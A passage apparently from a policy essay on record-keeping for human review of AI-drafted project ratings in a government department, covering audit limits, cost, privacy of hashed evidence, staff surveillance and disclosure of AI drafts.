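5. Has anyone altered the record since the reviewer signed it? The auditor can recalculate the codes and compare the last one with the copy outside the department.

The record cannot answer two other questions.

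1. Did the reviewer think? The evidence was open for more than two hours before the first rating, but the reviewer may have spent one of them at lunch. The written reason is better evidence because it mentions a fact that was in the letter and not in the AI draft. But a reviewer can give good reasons for a colour they chose on instinct.
2. Did the project manager upload everything? A damaging test result that stayed on the project manager's computer would leave no trace in the record. An auditor would have to interview the engineers, as a good reviewer would.

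A record like this can also help officials explain a decision to the people it affects. *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, says that people may seek the reasons for a decision under the Official Information Act, and tells regulators to document AI's role clearly. The ministry sees it as a sign of overreliance on AI when an agency cannot explain why its staff accepted or rejected an AI output.

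### Cost, privacy, surveillance and disclosure

The software fills in most of the record, so the main burden is the reviewer's time. Without AI, the reports take 50 hours a month. The AI-first design would save 33 of those hours, while the reviewer-first design would save three. A finance director could fairly ask why the department should buy the tool at all. The reason would be to get a second opinion on every project. If the department wants to save time, the narrative-only design is the better choice.

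The time saved by the AI-first approach may also be less useful than it looks. The National Audit Office warns that speeding up single steps does not automatically speed up work that needs approvals or human judgement, and that minutes saved across many tasks rarely add up to a useful block of time.

Only some documents need a full record. The CDDO model suggests usage logs for the least risky tools, such as internal searches, and full traceability for the most critical uses. A department could reserve the nine fields for ratings that affect money, safety or people's rights.

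Privacy is a harder problem, because the evidence may contain patients' details or complaints about named staff, and a log that keeps every source and draft will copy them. The CDDO model calls for keeping personal data in prompts and logs to a minimum. A record can refer to a document by its location and hash instead of copying the text. If the department stores the documents outside the hash chain, it can later delete one and the chain will still pass the auditor's check. If it also adds a string of random characters to each document before calculating the hash, and deletes those characters along with the document, the remaining hash is of no practical use for recovering the text. Lawyers may still disagree about whether that hash counts as personal data.

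Staff may reasonably object that a log of when they opened each file is surveillance. The log could also distort their work. If managers treated a high override rate as a sign of diligence, a reviewer could raise theirs by changing a few colours at random. The department could give managers figures only for whole teams, and let auditors look at an individual's log only when examining a particular rating. But it should keep the data, because the Ministry for Regulation wants regulators to review how people engage with AI output as well as how the AI performs, and this requires some record of what people do.

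The log can also protect the reviewer. If a bad rating came on a day when the reviewer had 15 reports to sign, the log will record that. The reviewer can then prove how little time the department allowed, which makes it easier to challenge being treated as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The objection to disclosing drafts is strong, because journalists could request them under freedom of information law. Suppose the AI suggested red and the reviewer chose amber for good reasons. A headline saying the department "overruled AI warning" would be accurate but misleading, and a reviewer who feared it might choose red to be safe. UK law has exemptions that can protect some internal advice, but they usually depend on a public interest test, so the department cannot promise reviewers that drafts will stay secret.

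The department could borrow one of California's rules and state in every record that an AI draft is not the official's statement. It could also publish overall figures each year, including how often reviewers disagreed with the AI and what experts later concluded about those cases. A single disagreement would then look less like a scandal. Reviewers would still have some reason to fear bad headlines. Deleting the drafts would remove that fear, but an auditor could then no longer tell which of the report's reasons the reviewer had written.
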